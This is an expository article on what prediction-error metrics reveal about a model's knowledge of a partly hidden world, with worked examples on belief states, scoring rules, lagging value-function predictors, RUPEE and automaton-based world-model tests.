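# What evaluation metrics show about a predictive model's knowledge of a partly hidden world

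## Prediction, knowledge and hidden state

A predictive model takes a record of what has happened so far and returns probabilities for what comes next. Forecasters use such models to predict the weather, and engineers train them on video, robot logs and text. When a model covers an environment in which something acts, such as a building with a robot in it, researchers tend to call it a world model, though they disagree about how much the term includes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A narrower definition suits a discussion of measurement better, in which a world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next in an environment, often given an action.

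People usually judge a predictive model by comparing its forecasts with what then happened, and they often take a low error as evidence that the model knows its world. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) object to this inference in *What's a good prediction?* because a more accurate model is not necessarily more useful. The inference is weakest when part of the world is hidden. A high error may then be the lowest that any model could achieve from the available observations, and a low error may come from periods when the hidden part made no difference.

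### Two corridors that look alike

The standard description of a partly hidden world is the partially observable Markov decision process, which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains for artificial intelligence researchers. At each moment the environment has a state, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. When an agent takes an action, the state changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent then receives an observation, whose probabilities depend on the new state. The agent never sees the state itself and has only the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far.

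Kaelbling and colleagues begin with a robot lost in an office block. A smaller building with two corridors, A and B, shows the same difficulty. The corridors have the same carpet, lights and length. Each has one door near the far end, on the left in A and on the right in B, which comes into view only on the last step. Half of the robot's walks are in A and half are in B. Before the last step, the camera returns the same picture in both corridors, so A and B are aliased states, meaning different hidden states that produce the same current observation. A robot that responds only to its latest picture has to do the same thing in both corridors until the door comes into view.

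Now there is a lamp at the entrance. In A the lamp is blue on nine walks out of ten and yellow on the other, and in B the colours are swapped. The robot passes the lamp on its first step and never sees it again. When it nears the door, the current picture is as uninformative as before, but the history includes the lamp's colour, which is evidence of whether the robot is in A or B.

The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the history. Before the lamp it is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. After a blue lamp, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, and the blank stretch of corridor that follows leaves that figure where it was. The general recipe has the same form. Write b(s) for the old belief in state s, T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observation o on arrival. The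 new belief is then

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Even an uneventful observation can shift a belief. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, four squares stand in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look the same. An agent that is equally unsure among the three plain squares tries to step east. The move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. The agent does not see the goal, so the probabilities it assigns to the first, second and fourth squares change from a third each to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After it tries to step east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736.

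A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, further detail of the history adds no information about the current state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes how to derive the best forecast in two steps for sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose unseen state changes from step to step and emits symbols. The first step computes the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. The second averages the forecasts that those states would give, weighted by their probabilities. In the building, the probability of "door on the left" equals the probability of A, because the door is always on the left in A and never in B.

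### What a forecast costs

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives two standard penalties for scoring that forecast. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability x and outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no), the squared error, or Brier score, is (x − y)². Log loss is −log x if the event happens and −log(1 − x) if it does not. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

In the building without the lamp, the best forecast is 0.5, which has a log loss of 1 bit whichever side the door is on. Favoring either side raises the average loss. For example, a forecast of 0.7 for "left" averages 1.126 bits, because it increases the loss in B by more than it reduces the loss in A.

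With the lamp, the best forecast after blue is 0.9. Its log loss is 0.152 bits on the nine walks in ten where the lamp indicates the correct side and 3.322 bits on the tenth, an average of 0.469 bits. A yellow lamp gives the same average by symmetry. This average is the conditional entropy of the door's side given the lamp, which is the uncertainty that remains once the colour is known. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), on why transformers (the neural networks behind most language models) can fail to learn from noisy inputs, also uses conditional entropy to measure how hard the next bit of a sequence is to predict.

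No model can do better than this on average. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives the general inequality for a model that predicts a sequence one token at a time, where a token is a unit such as a piece of a word. At each position, the expected log loss is at least the entropy of the next token given the preceding ones, and the two are equal only if the model's conditional probabilities are the true ones.

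Excess loss is the part of a model's loss above that floor. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat scores as rewards rather than penalties and call the same shortfall the divergence. For log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast. For squared error on a yes-or-no event, it is (x − p)², where x is the forecast and p is the true probability. After a blue lamp, where p is 0.9, the expected figures are as follows.

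| Forecast of "door on the left" | Log loss (bits) | Excess | Squared error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 0.8 | 0.522 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0.098 | 0.008 |

Both penalties are lowest at 0.9, but they rank 0.8 and 0.99 differently. Log loss is much lower at 0.8 than at 0.99, because it adds a severe penalty for a confident mistake, while squared error is slightly lower at 0.99. Choosing a penalty to rank two imperfect models therefore means choosing which mistakes to count heavily.

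The agreement at 0.9 arises because log loss and squared error are both strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast beats the true probability on average, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse on average. Accuracy, in the usual sense of the share of correct guesses, is proper but not strictly proper. After a blue lamp, for example, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.9 both lead to the guess "left", which is right nine times in ten.

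This makes prediction error a strong candidate for the main measure of a model. Under a strictly proper rule, the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected loss, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected loss higher. The tester does not have to inspect the model's internals or define understanding. A low enough loss also requires memory, since no forecaster can reach 0.469 bits in the building without remembering the lamp's colour along the corridor. Riechers and colleagues argue more generally that a model that predicts the future as well as possible benefits from an implicit model of how the data arise, whose hidden states it updates as it reads.

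But the guarantee holds only for the histories in the test. Kearney and colleagues note that an error measured from an agent's own experience covers only the observations the agent encountered, not the other possible states of the world. They also construct a predictor that lags behind its signal but scores better than one that anticipates it. The guarantee also applies only to a model whose error is at the floor, and testers usually have a model whose error is some distance above a floor they don't know.

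A loss of 1 bit per door doesn't by itself show whether a model could have forecast better. It is the best score the history allows if the building has no lamp, but if there is a lamp, the model has not used it and loses 0.531 bits per door more than necessary. Gneiting and Raftery warn of this problem in weather forecasting, where scores from different places or seasons mix up how predictable the weather was with how well the forecaster did. Meteorologists often respond with skill scores, which rescale performance so that a reference forecast gets 0 and an ideal one gets 1. The ideal is usually a forecast that names the outcome in advance, though, so even the best possible forecaster can get a middling score. For example, with log loss and a reference forecast of 0.5, perfect use of the lamp gives a skill score of 0.531. Skill scores are also generally not proper, even when they are based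 on a proper scoring rule.

Excess loss separates the two cases if the tester knows the floor, which is the lowest loss any model could achieve. A tester who built the environment can calculate it. With a large body of natural text or video, the tester can only estimate it, usually from the best available model, which may also fail to account for the same lamp.

The floor also depends on how much of the history a model can use. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, distinguish the best forecast given the full history from the best forecast given only the last M observations. If the lamp is thirty steps back and the model reads twenty, its lowest possible loss is 1 bit again. That is 0.531 bits above the floor for the full history, but no higher than the floor for the model's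 own window. For hidden Markov models, Akman and colleagues show that the error from cutting the history short shrinks exponentially as the window grows, provided that new observations correct a belief that started out wrong. The corridor fails that condition because, after the lamp, nothing the robot sees could correct a wrong belief until the door appears.

### Averages over many steps

Test scores are averages, and most steps of a long walk have nothing to do with doors. If the robot moves around the whole building and the last step of a corridor makes up 2% of the test, a model that ignores the lamp has an average loss higher by 0.02 × 0.531, or about 0.011 bits. A second model that remembers the lamp but predicts every other step about 0.011 bits worse would get the same overall score.

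Something similar happens in language modelling, where the usual summary metric is perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Fang and colleagues that perplexity often misleads in long texts because averaging over thousands of tokens may hide the useful signal.

*Forgetting Transformer* (2025) describes another distortion. If a model's loss falls as it reads and then levels off, the running average of the loss keeps falling, because the high-loss early tokens make up a shrinking share of it. A reader of the perplexity curve would wrongly conclude that the model was still gaining from the longer context. The paper therefore reports the loss at each position separately. For the recurrent models in its comparison, that loss began to flatten at around 5,000 tokens and stopped improving after 10,000.

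A similar breakdown works in the building. Averaging over the door steps alone recovers the full 0.531 bits, but the tester has to know which steps those are. That is easy for whoever drew the floor plan and much harder for someone who has only ten million frames of video and may not suspect that there are two corridors.

### Five claims about what a model knows

Saying that a model knows its world can mean at least five things: that it predicts the tested observations, that it tracks hidden state, that it answers new questions about the same world, that it predicts the effects of actions imposed from outside, or that it supports good decisions on stated tasks. Evidence for one of these claims may be poor evidence for another.

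Loss on a test set directly measures how well a model forecasts the tested observations, but not how it arrives at its forecasts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Its accuracy is perfect, but they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. Similarly, a list of every possible walk the robot could take through the building, with the correct probability of each, would predict equally well.

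To track hidden state, a model must distinguish histories that lead to different futures, even when their next observations are the same. The robot may take thirty steps between the lamp and the door, during which A and B look identical. A model that discards the lamp's colour at the second step has no excess loss until the robot reaches the door. Riechers and colleagues note that, for sequences in general, two histories can share a next-token forecast and still differ in what comes later, so a model that merges them will predict worse at some point. But if two hidden states always lead to the same observations, whatever the agent does, a model cannot learn to distinguish them by forecasting.

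A tester can look for this kind of tracking in later behaviour or inside the network. Li and colleagues look inside, and say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read a representation of the world's state from its internal activity. They also require checks that the result is not a trivial consequence of the data. Good forecasting alone therefore does not meet their definition. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions for future work, so a network could meet the definition and still lack information that a planner needs.

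A model that answers old questions correctly might still fail on new ones. Suppose that every recorded walk enters from the south, with the door in A on the robot's left. If the robot enters from the north, the door is on its right. Anyone with a floor plan can work this out. A model with no excess loss on southern walks might still predict "left", since neither its training nor its test required it to represent the corridor as a place with two ends. Li and colleagues remark that the dispute about a system is often less about its performance on given inputs than about whether that performance has any chance of carrying over to others.

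Actions raise a separate difficulty because the behaviour policy, which chose the actions in the recorded data, may have used information that the record leaves out. For example, if a guard who knew the corridors steered the robot, its recorded left turns would lead to a door far more often than left turns chosen by coin toss. An observational prediction forecasts what follows an action in such records. An interventional prediction forecasts what follows when the action is set from outside, regardless of what the behaviour policy would have done. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, write interventional predictions with the operator "do", as in p(observation | history, do(action)), and argue that planning needs one for each course of action the agent might take.

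Recorded data contain only one of the possible courses of events for each moment. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that next-state error measures accuracy only on the futures that occurred, so a low error does not establish that the model has the differences between alternative actions right. Zhou and Zhang give an example with corridors, where moving left or right produces nearly the same images at first but puts the agent in different parts of the map. A model can predict both sets of images well and still represent the two moves as almost the same event.

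They concede that a sufficiently accurate model would distinguish the moves, given perfect state estimation, full observability and unlimited capacity. But they argue that real models have limited internal states and train on short imagined futures, so compression tends to remove distinctions that barely affect prediction error. That seems right, but how far a particular model is from the ideal remains an empirical question.

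Whether a model supports good decisions depends on the task. A robot needs information about the lamp if it has to leave by the door, but not if it has to vacuum the corridor. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) argues that two models can have similar total error but very different errors on the information that planning uses. A model with large errors on the carpet and the lights could still be more useful for planning how to leave by the door.

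Even when loss is measured on the relevant quantity, it can fail to reflect usefulness, because a decision often depends on a threshold. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in front of two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other, and −1 for listening, which gives the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if its belief that the tiger is behind the other one exceeds 0.9. It should therefore listen whether its belief is 0.6 or 0.85, although these are very different forecasts. Beliefs of 0.89 and 0.91 would be hard to tell apart by their average loss, but only the second leads the agent to open a door.

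## A predictor that lags behind the signal and still scores better

The lagging predictor that Kearney and colleagues constructed comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. Some researchers hope to express everything an agent knows as predictions of what it will sense, and they usually judge those predictions by their error. Kearney and colleagues describe cases in which judging by error leads to choosing the wrong predictor. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) had already described such cases.

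### Predictions as value functions

An ordinary value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from now on. A general value function does the same for any signal the agent can sense, such as contact with a wall or the angle of a joint. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, list the three choices that determine what such a prediction is about. The first is the signal to add up, called the cumulant. The others are the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the prediction assumes, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later signals count for less. If the discount is constant, the quantity to predict is the return,

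Gₜ = Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ + …,

where C is the cumulant. The value is the expected return, given what the agent observes now and assuming that it follows the policy. For example, if the cumulant is a bump sensor and the policy is to keep walking forward, the value is high near a wall and low far from one.

The agent estimates a value by turning its observation into a list of numbers called features, multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding up the results. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error, δ = Cₜ₊₁ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ, where V is its estimate. This error is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the signal the agent has just received. The agent then adjusts the weights to reduce the gap, by an amount that depends on a number called the step size. Two value functions can estimate the same quantity but give different results because they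 use different features or step sizes.

The agent never observes the expected return, so testers use the empirical return error. They record the signals that followed each estimate and compare their discounted sum with the estimate. How long the record must be depends on the discount. Ten steps are plenty at a discount of 0.3, but at 0.99 the signals more than 100 steps ahead still have 37% of the total weight.

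### One cycle worked by hand

Kearney and colleagues use a square pulse, a signal that switches between 0 and 1, with a discount of 0.3. Suppose, for example, the pulse is off for ten steps, on for the next ten, and then repeats. Multiplying the return by 0.7 gives it the same range as the signal. The scaled return reaches 1 on the last step before the pulse comes on, because the return sums the signal starting from the next step. It is 0.3 one step earlier and 0.09 the step before that. It also falls before the pulse goes off, in the same way.

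The copying estimate of this return always equals the current signal, so it changes only once the pulse has changed. The shifted estimate rises and falls exactly when the return does, but it is always 0.35 too high.

| Steps | Signal | Scaled return | Squared error, copying | Squared error, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0 | below 0.03 | 0.001 in all | 0.8575 in all |
| 8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.1225 |
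| 9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.1225 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.1225 |
| 11–17 | 1 | above 0.97 | 0.001 in all | 0.8575 in all |
| 18 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.1225 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.1225 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.1225 |
| Total | | | 2.198 | 2.450 |

The copying estimate has the lower total error, even though it never warns of a change. It is almost exactly right during the long stretches when nothing happens, and this outweighs its two large mistakes. Kearney and colleagues point out that a prediction that identifies a collision only after it happens doesn't help an agent trying to avoid it.

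The shifted estimate is also much easier to correct, since subtracting 0.35 from it gives a perfect forecast. No such correction works for the copying estimate, because it is 0 on both the first and tenth off steps, and only the tenth comes just before a switch. An agent that sees only the current signal cannot tell the ten off steps apart (they are aliased states). Its best estimates are about 0.14 when the pulse is off and 0.86 when it is on, for a total squared error of 1.79. An agent that counts the steps can reduce that total to zero. The copying estimate's error is therefore fairly close to the minimum for a model with no memory, and it does not show that the estimate tracks the hidden position in the cycle.

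Like a proper scoring rule, squared error still rewards the right answer, so a predictor that gave the true expected return would beat both of these. The conflict arises only in rankings among imperfect models, and it depends on the details of their errors. If the shifted estimate were off by 0.3 instead of 0.35, its squared error would total 1.8 and it would score better.

The exact delay matters too. In the 2020 version of the paper, the lagging estimate repeats the signal from the previous time step, and in the journal version it returns the last observed value. A copy one full step late makes one more large mistake after each switch. Its total in this cycle is about 4.2, so it would lose to the shifted estimate.

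The result also depends on which steps the tester counts. If the pulse stayed off for 100 steps and on for 100, the copying estimate would still total about 2.2 per cycle, because it makes mistakes only near the switches, while the shifted estimate would total 24.5. Even an estimate with perfect timing would lose to the copying estimate if it was off by 0.11 at every step. But if the tester scored only the last two steps before each switch, the copying estimate would total 2.18 and the shifted one 0.49.

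A skill score would help only partly. If the copying estimate is the reference forecast, its skill is 0, which correctly shows that it adds nothing to the current sensor reading. But the shifted estimate has a skill of −0.11, so it still ranks below the copying estimate.

### A robot arm and a road lined with false barns

Kearney and Pilarski had already found the same pattern in data from a robotic arm that a person used to manipulate objects. They trained two value functions to predict the angle of the elbow motor, with a discount of 0.99, which corresponds to about 2.5 seconds of movement. Both used the same learning rule and step size (0.033) and differed only in how they turned observations into features. One prediction followed the angle. The other rose and fell before the angle did, yet it had the larger error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

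Kearney and Pilarski present this comparison as plotted curves for one signal and do not report the size of the gap. The comparison is good evidence that the pattern occurs in real data, but it does not show how often. They say the two predictions are typical of those that help to control bionic limbs. In existing systems, engineers choose the predictions by hand and can see when one of them merely follows its signal. A system that chose its own predictions based on their error would not have that check.

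Kearney and Pilarski treat the choice between the two elbow predictions as a question about knowledge. A traditional analysis in philosophy holds that someone knows a thing if they believe it, it is true, and they are justified in believing it. The justification requirement excludes luck, so a stranger who guesses the way to the nearest café and happens to be right did not know the way. The analysis has well-known problems, and they note that Edmund Gettier argued against it in 1963. They use it as a starting point, leave belief aside, and ask what truth and justification could mean for a value function.

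They propose that an estimate is true to the extent that it matches the observed return. For justification, they consider reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. A reliabilist could use prediction error to judge both truth and justification, since a predictor with a low average error is usually about right. The prediction that only follows the elbow would then be the better candidate for knowledge.

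Kearney and Pilarski argue against this with a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A man driving through the countryside sees a barn and correctly believes that it is one. Unknown to him, the district is full of barn facades, fronts with nothing behind them, and he would have taken any of them for a barn. His way of recognising barns mostly fails in this district but works well across the country, so whether it is reliable depends on which area is considered. Kearney and Pilarski draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that nothing in the world makes one set of cases the correct one to count.

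A predictor that outputs random numbers can be exactly right on a single step, so one step can't show that a predictor is reliable. Testing a real robot in every possible state isn't feasible, so an evaluation has to use a selection of states. Any selection gives a definite error for each predictor, but a different selection may reverse their ranking, as it does for the pulse.

The analogy is inexact because the driver is right by luck, whereas the prediction that follows the elbow has a low error because a joint angle often stays close to its current value for a while. The argument also works better against reliability as a definition of knowledge than against error as a practical test. A purpose often determines which states to test on, even if nothing in the world does. Someone who wants a warning of collisions has good reason to measure error on the steps just before contact, and on those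 steps squared error ranks the two pulse estimates sensibly. But choosing test states by purpose is less help to the designers Kearney and Pilarski have in mind, who want an agent to build up general knowledge before anyone has decided what it is for.

### How a bad touch prediction spoils two others

Kearney and colleagues next examined what happens when other predictions depend on a bad one. They placed an agent in the game Minecraft, in a square pen 30 blocks by 30 and two blocks high. Each wall had a different colour along its base. The agent used 100 randomly chosen pixels from a 320-by-480 image and a sensor that detected whether it was touching something.

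The agent learned three general value functions. The basic one, touch, predicted whether the agent would feel a surface if it reached out. Touch-left and touch-right predicted what the touch prediction would be if the agent turned left or right, so their cumulant was another prediction instead of a sensor reading. Kearney and colleagues see this layering as a way to build more abstract knowledge, such as a sense of the space around the agent.

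They built two versions of this set of predictions. In one, the touch prediction used tile coding, which divides the inputs into overlapping grids and has a yes-or-no feature for each cell, so the forecast could depend on what was in view. In the other, the touch prediction had a single feature that was always 1, so its forecast equaled its one weight, whatever the camera showed. Learning raised that weight when the agent touched a wall, so the forecast repeated what the touch sensor had already registered. Touch-left and touch-right used the same kinds of features in both versions, including the pixels, so the versions differed mainly in the quality of the touch prediction they depended on.

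The agent did not always act as a prediction assumed. For example, it did not turn left every time it updated touch-left. Learning about one policy from data generated by another, called the behaviour policy, is known as off-policy learning. A common correction is to weight each step by how much more likely its action is under the assumed policy than under the behaviour policy. But the recorded signals come from the actions the agent took, so testers cannot simply add them up to get the empirical return error.

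Kearney and colleagues instead used RUPEE, the Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate. They credit it to White (2015), who in *Developing a Predictive Approach to Knowledge* introduced an online estimate of off-policy learning progress and used it to follow thousands of predictions at once. The formula is

RUPEE = √|h · avg(δe)|.

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, and e is a fading record of which features were recently active. The average of their product over recent steps has one entry per feature, which measures how strongly the errors are related to that feature. The vector h is a second set of weights that learns to predict δ from the same features. If the errors are no longer related to any of the model's features, every entry of the average is zero, and so is RUPEE.

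A RUPEE of zero therefore means that a linear model has learned all it can from its own features, though those features may be nearly useless. In the pulse example, a model whose only feature is always 1 might give a constant estimate of 0.5. Its temporal-difference error is then +0.35 when the next signal is on and −0.35 when it is off. These errors average to zero over a full cycle, so the model's RUPEE is zero. Yet its squared error against the return is about 4.3 per cycle, nearly twice that of the copying estimate.

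A model with many features has more weights to adjust, and any remaining relation between its errors and one of those features raises its RUPEE. It can therefore have a higher RUPEE than the model with one constant feature while making much better forecasts. This happened in the experiment, where the constant-feature touch prediction accumulated less RUPEE than the tile-coded one over 250,000 steps, averaged across 30 trials.

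The two models' forecasts were very different. Kearney and colleagues looked at 150 occasions, five from each trial, on which the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, which put the wall on its right. The tile-coded touch prediction anticipated contact better than the constant-feature one, and the touch-right prediction based on it came close to the truth. With the constant-feature model, the touch-right prediction indicated a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and the touch-left prediction indicated a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from the wall.

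These failures follow from how the predictions depend on each other. Touch-left is meant to learn what the touch prediction would be after a left turn. If touch only reflects whether the agent recently touched a wall, its value after the turn carries little information about what is on the left. Touch-left's own features are good, but it is learning to predict the wrong quantity. This problem doesn't show up in its own error, which is measured against the same faulty target. The RUPEE of touch-left and touch-right was in fact only slightly higher in the version with the constant-feature model.

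The experiment supports the conclusion that RUPEE is a poor basis for comparing models with different features. Kearney and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness. But they acknowledge that RUPEE does not measure accuracy, and the tile-coded network did better when they compared the forecasts with the true position of the walls. A tester who measured accuracy against the truth would therefore have picked the right model in this pen. Designers use substitutes like RUPEE because most environments are too complicated for a tester to obtain the truth.

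### Weights divided by step sizes

Kearney and Pilarski had suggested that internal signals from the learning process might help justify a prediction. Kearney and colleagues turned this into a measurement by giving each feature its own step size and letting the agent adjust it. A feature's step size grows when its weight keeps moving in the same direction, because one larger move would have been more efficient. It shrinks when successive moves are unrelated, because the weight has probably been overshooting. A small step size is then a sign that the weight has settled.

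The first attempt to tell good predictions from bad ones used step size alone. This worked for touch-left and touch-right. The step sizes of these predictors stayed at about 0.25 throughout in the version with the constant-feature touch model, but declined as the predictions improved in the tile-coded version. The method did not work for touch itself, because a single constant weight can also settle, and late in learning the step sizes of the two touch predictors were not appreciably different.

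They therefore averaged |w|/α, the absolute size of each weight divided by its step size. A feature scores highly if its weight is stable and large enough to matter to the forecast. For example, with a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 scores 50 and a weight of 0.05 scores 5. This measure separated the good and bad versions of all three predictions. The constant-feature touch model scored low because its one weight stayed small.

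An agent can compute this score while it learns, without access to the true positions of the walls. But the evidence comes from one simple pen and from linear learners, in which each weight belongs to a fixed feature. The two touch models were also extreme cases, since one had informative features and the other had none. The experiment does not establish whether |w|/α could rank two mediocre models that both use the camera.

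The score also depends on scale. If the cumulant were ten times larger, the weights would grow to match, and the score could rise without the model predicting any better. With a single constant feature, the weight equals the forecast, so it would also be larger for a signal that is on most of the time. In a deep neural network, the features change during training, and the same function can often be written with larger weights in one layer and smaller ones in the next, so the score would need some adjustment to be meaningful.

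Other experiments suggest that step sizes respond to more than relevance. *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*, Kearney's doctoral thesis (2023), reports tests from 2019 and 2020 papers on data from a prosthetic arm with 108 sensor signals. In one test, strong random noise replaced the readings of four elbow sensors. The average step size in the predictions of those four signals fell from 0.00065 to 0.00037, as it should for uninformative inputs. The error on the other 104 signals was about 500,000, compared with 1.3 million for a learner with a fixed step size.

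In another test, the four sensors were stuck near a constant value with slight noise. The step sizes increased, and the largest was about twice the largest in normal operation. Kearney suggests that the noise kept activating different features while the signal itself barely changed, and notes that the larger step sizes did not necessarily improve the representation. They helped detect the fault, but a tester who took a large step size as a sign of relevance would have been misled. The thesis also describes its method for assessing value functions as a heuristic that combines accuracy with the usefulness of the features.

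### Choosing predictions by what they are used for

Another response is to judge a prediction by whether it helps the agent act. Kearney, Koop and colleagues (2022), in *What Should I Know?*, let an agent revise what its value functions predict. The predictions are among the inputs to a control learner, which chooses the agent's actions and estimates the reward they will bring. The method calculates how the control learner's error would change if a prediction had a slightly different cumulant or policy and adjusts them accordingly, without rewarding a low error in the prediction itself.

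They tested this in Monsoon World, where the agent looks after a field through alternating seasons of drought and monsoon. At each step it either waters the field or leaves it alone. Watering in a drought or leaving the field alone in a monsoon earns a reward of 1, and the wrong choice earns nothing. The agent can see whether the crops grew but never sees the season.

A designer who understood this world could specify two helpful predictions, one for how long until watering would produce growth and one for how long until not watering would. With a discount of 0.9 and a sum that stops at the first success, the return is 1 if growth comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if one step after that. These values would therefore show where the agent is in the hidden cycle.

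An agent with only the raw observations did no better than chance, and one that received the season as an input was close to optimal. Agents that chose their own two predictions performed about as well as the hand-designed solution in 29 of 30 trials. Their predictions differed slightly from those a designer would have picked, with one assuming a policy of almost never watering and the other a policy of watering about a fifth of the time. In the failed trial, the predictions did not rise and fall with the seasons, and the agent averaged a reward of 0.5 per step, about what it would have earned without them.

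This is better evidence of usefulness than a low prediction error, because the predictions gave the control learner information it needed about the hidden season. But it applies to only one controller and one reward. In Monsoon World, even an accurate prediction would get no credit if it made no difference to watering, though the agent might need it for its next task.

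## A route model that makes valid turns without a coherent street map

To test a model's knowledge without depending on one task, a tester has to compare the model with the world itself. The tester can do this exactly if the world has a finite number of states and known rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues designed such a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) and applied it to neural networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. The networks almost never proposed an illegal turn, but their longer responses did not fit together into a coherent street map.

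Each network receives a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "east, north, east". It receives no map or street signs, so the taxi's location is a hidden state, but the starting point and the turns determine that location exactly. A correct belief state therefore puts all of its probability on one intersection, and missing information cannot explain a mistake about the streets ahead.

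### Exact prediction and legal continuations

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and a sequence of symbols is valid if it ends in one of them. Vafa and colleagues use a simple kind in which every state is accepting except a dead end, which all illegal symbols lead to. A sequence is then valid exactly when each symbol is legal where it occurs. In Manhattan, the state is the current intersection together with the destination. The symbols are compass directions and an end marker, which is legal only at the destination.

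Write L_W(q) for the set of valid continuations from state q, and L_m(s) for the continuations that a model can generate, with positive probability, after the history s. The model recovers the automaton if

L_m(s) = L_W(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to q.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if its next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every valid history it gives positive probability to every legal token and to no others. A continuation is valid if each token is legal given the tokens before it, and the model can generate it if each token has positive probability given those same tokens. If the model's next-token predictions are exact, it can therefore generate all the valid continuations and no others.

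Unlike zero excess loss, this standard does not depend on the sizes of the probabilities, so a model that gives one legal turn 0.99 and the other 0.01 can meet it. But it applies to every valid history, including those that no test set contains.

The result seems to support the next-token test, a common check that measures how often a model's top prediction is legal. If a perfect score means that the model has recovered everything, a score of 99% might seem to mean that it has recovered nearly everything.

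### A guesser that is right in 99% of states

Vafa and colleagues refute this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a seven-column grid until it is full, continuing even after someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 stores nothing about the board, yet it can go wrong only when some column is full. With 1,000 rows, each column can have any of 1,001 heights, so (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of boards have no full column.

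The guesser does so well because nearly all boards allow the same next moves. Telling two boards apart takes a longer sequence of moves that is valid from one but not the other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two different states in the smallest automaton for a language.

Suppose two boards each have two columns and three rows. Board X has two disks on the left and none on the right, and board Y has one on each side. Both columns are open on both boards, so no single move distinguishes them. Playing left twice does, because Y has room for two more disks on the left and X has room for only one.

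Vafa and colleagues call the set of continuations that are valid from both states the Myhill–Nerode interior. The Myhill–Nerode boundary contains the continuations that are valid from one state and become invalid from the other only at the last move. For Y against X, the boundary has six sequences. Each has exactly two lefts, including the last move, and at most two rights. The interior can be very large on bigger boards. For one pair of seven-column boards, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that do not distinguish the two boards, although the shortest boundary sequence has only four moves.

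### Compression and distinction

A neural network usually gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a tester has to decide what counts as accepting a continuation. In their main results, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01.

Sequence compression uses pairs of histories that end in the same state. For example, a taxi with the same destination might reach a corner by going east and then north, or north and then east. The streets ahead are the same, so the network should accept the same continuations. If it accepts "north, north, west" after one history and rejects it after the other, the pair scores 0. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations after one history and check every token after the other. The pair scores 1 only if they find no disagreements.

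Sequence distinction uses histories that end in different states. Recall is the share of sequences in the true boundary that the network accepts after one history and rejects after the other. If it does this for four of the six sequences that separate Y from X, its recall is 0.67. Precision is the share of the network's own separating sequences that really separate the states. If the network separates the two histories with five sequences, and three of them are valid from Y and invalid from X, its precision is 0.6.

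Neither compression nor distinction is enough alone. The uniform guesser in cumulative Connect-4 accepts the same continuations after every history, so it has perfect compression and a distinction recall of 0. A model that treated every history as a separate place could have high distinction recall but poor compression.

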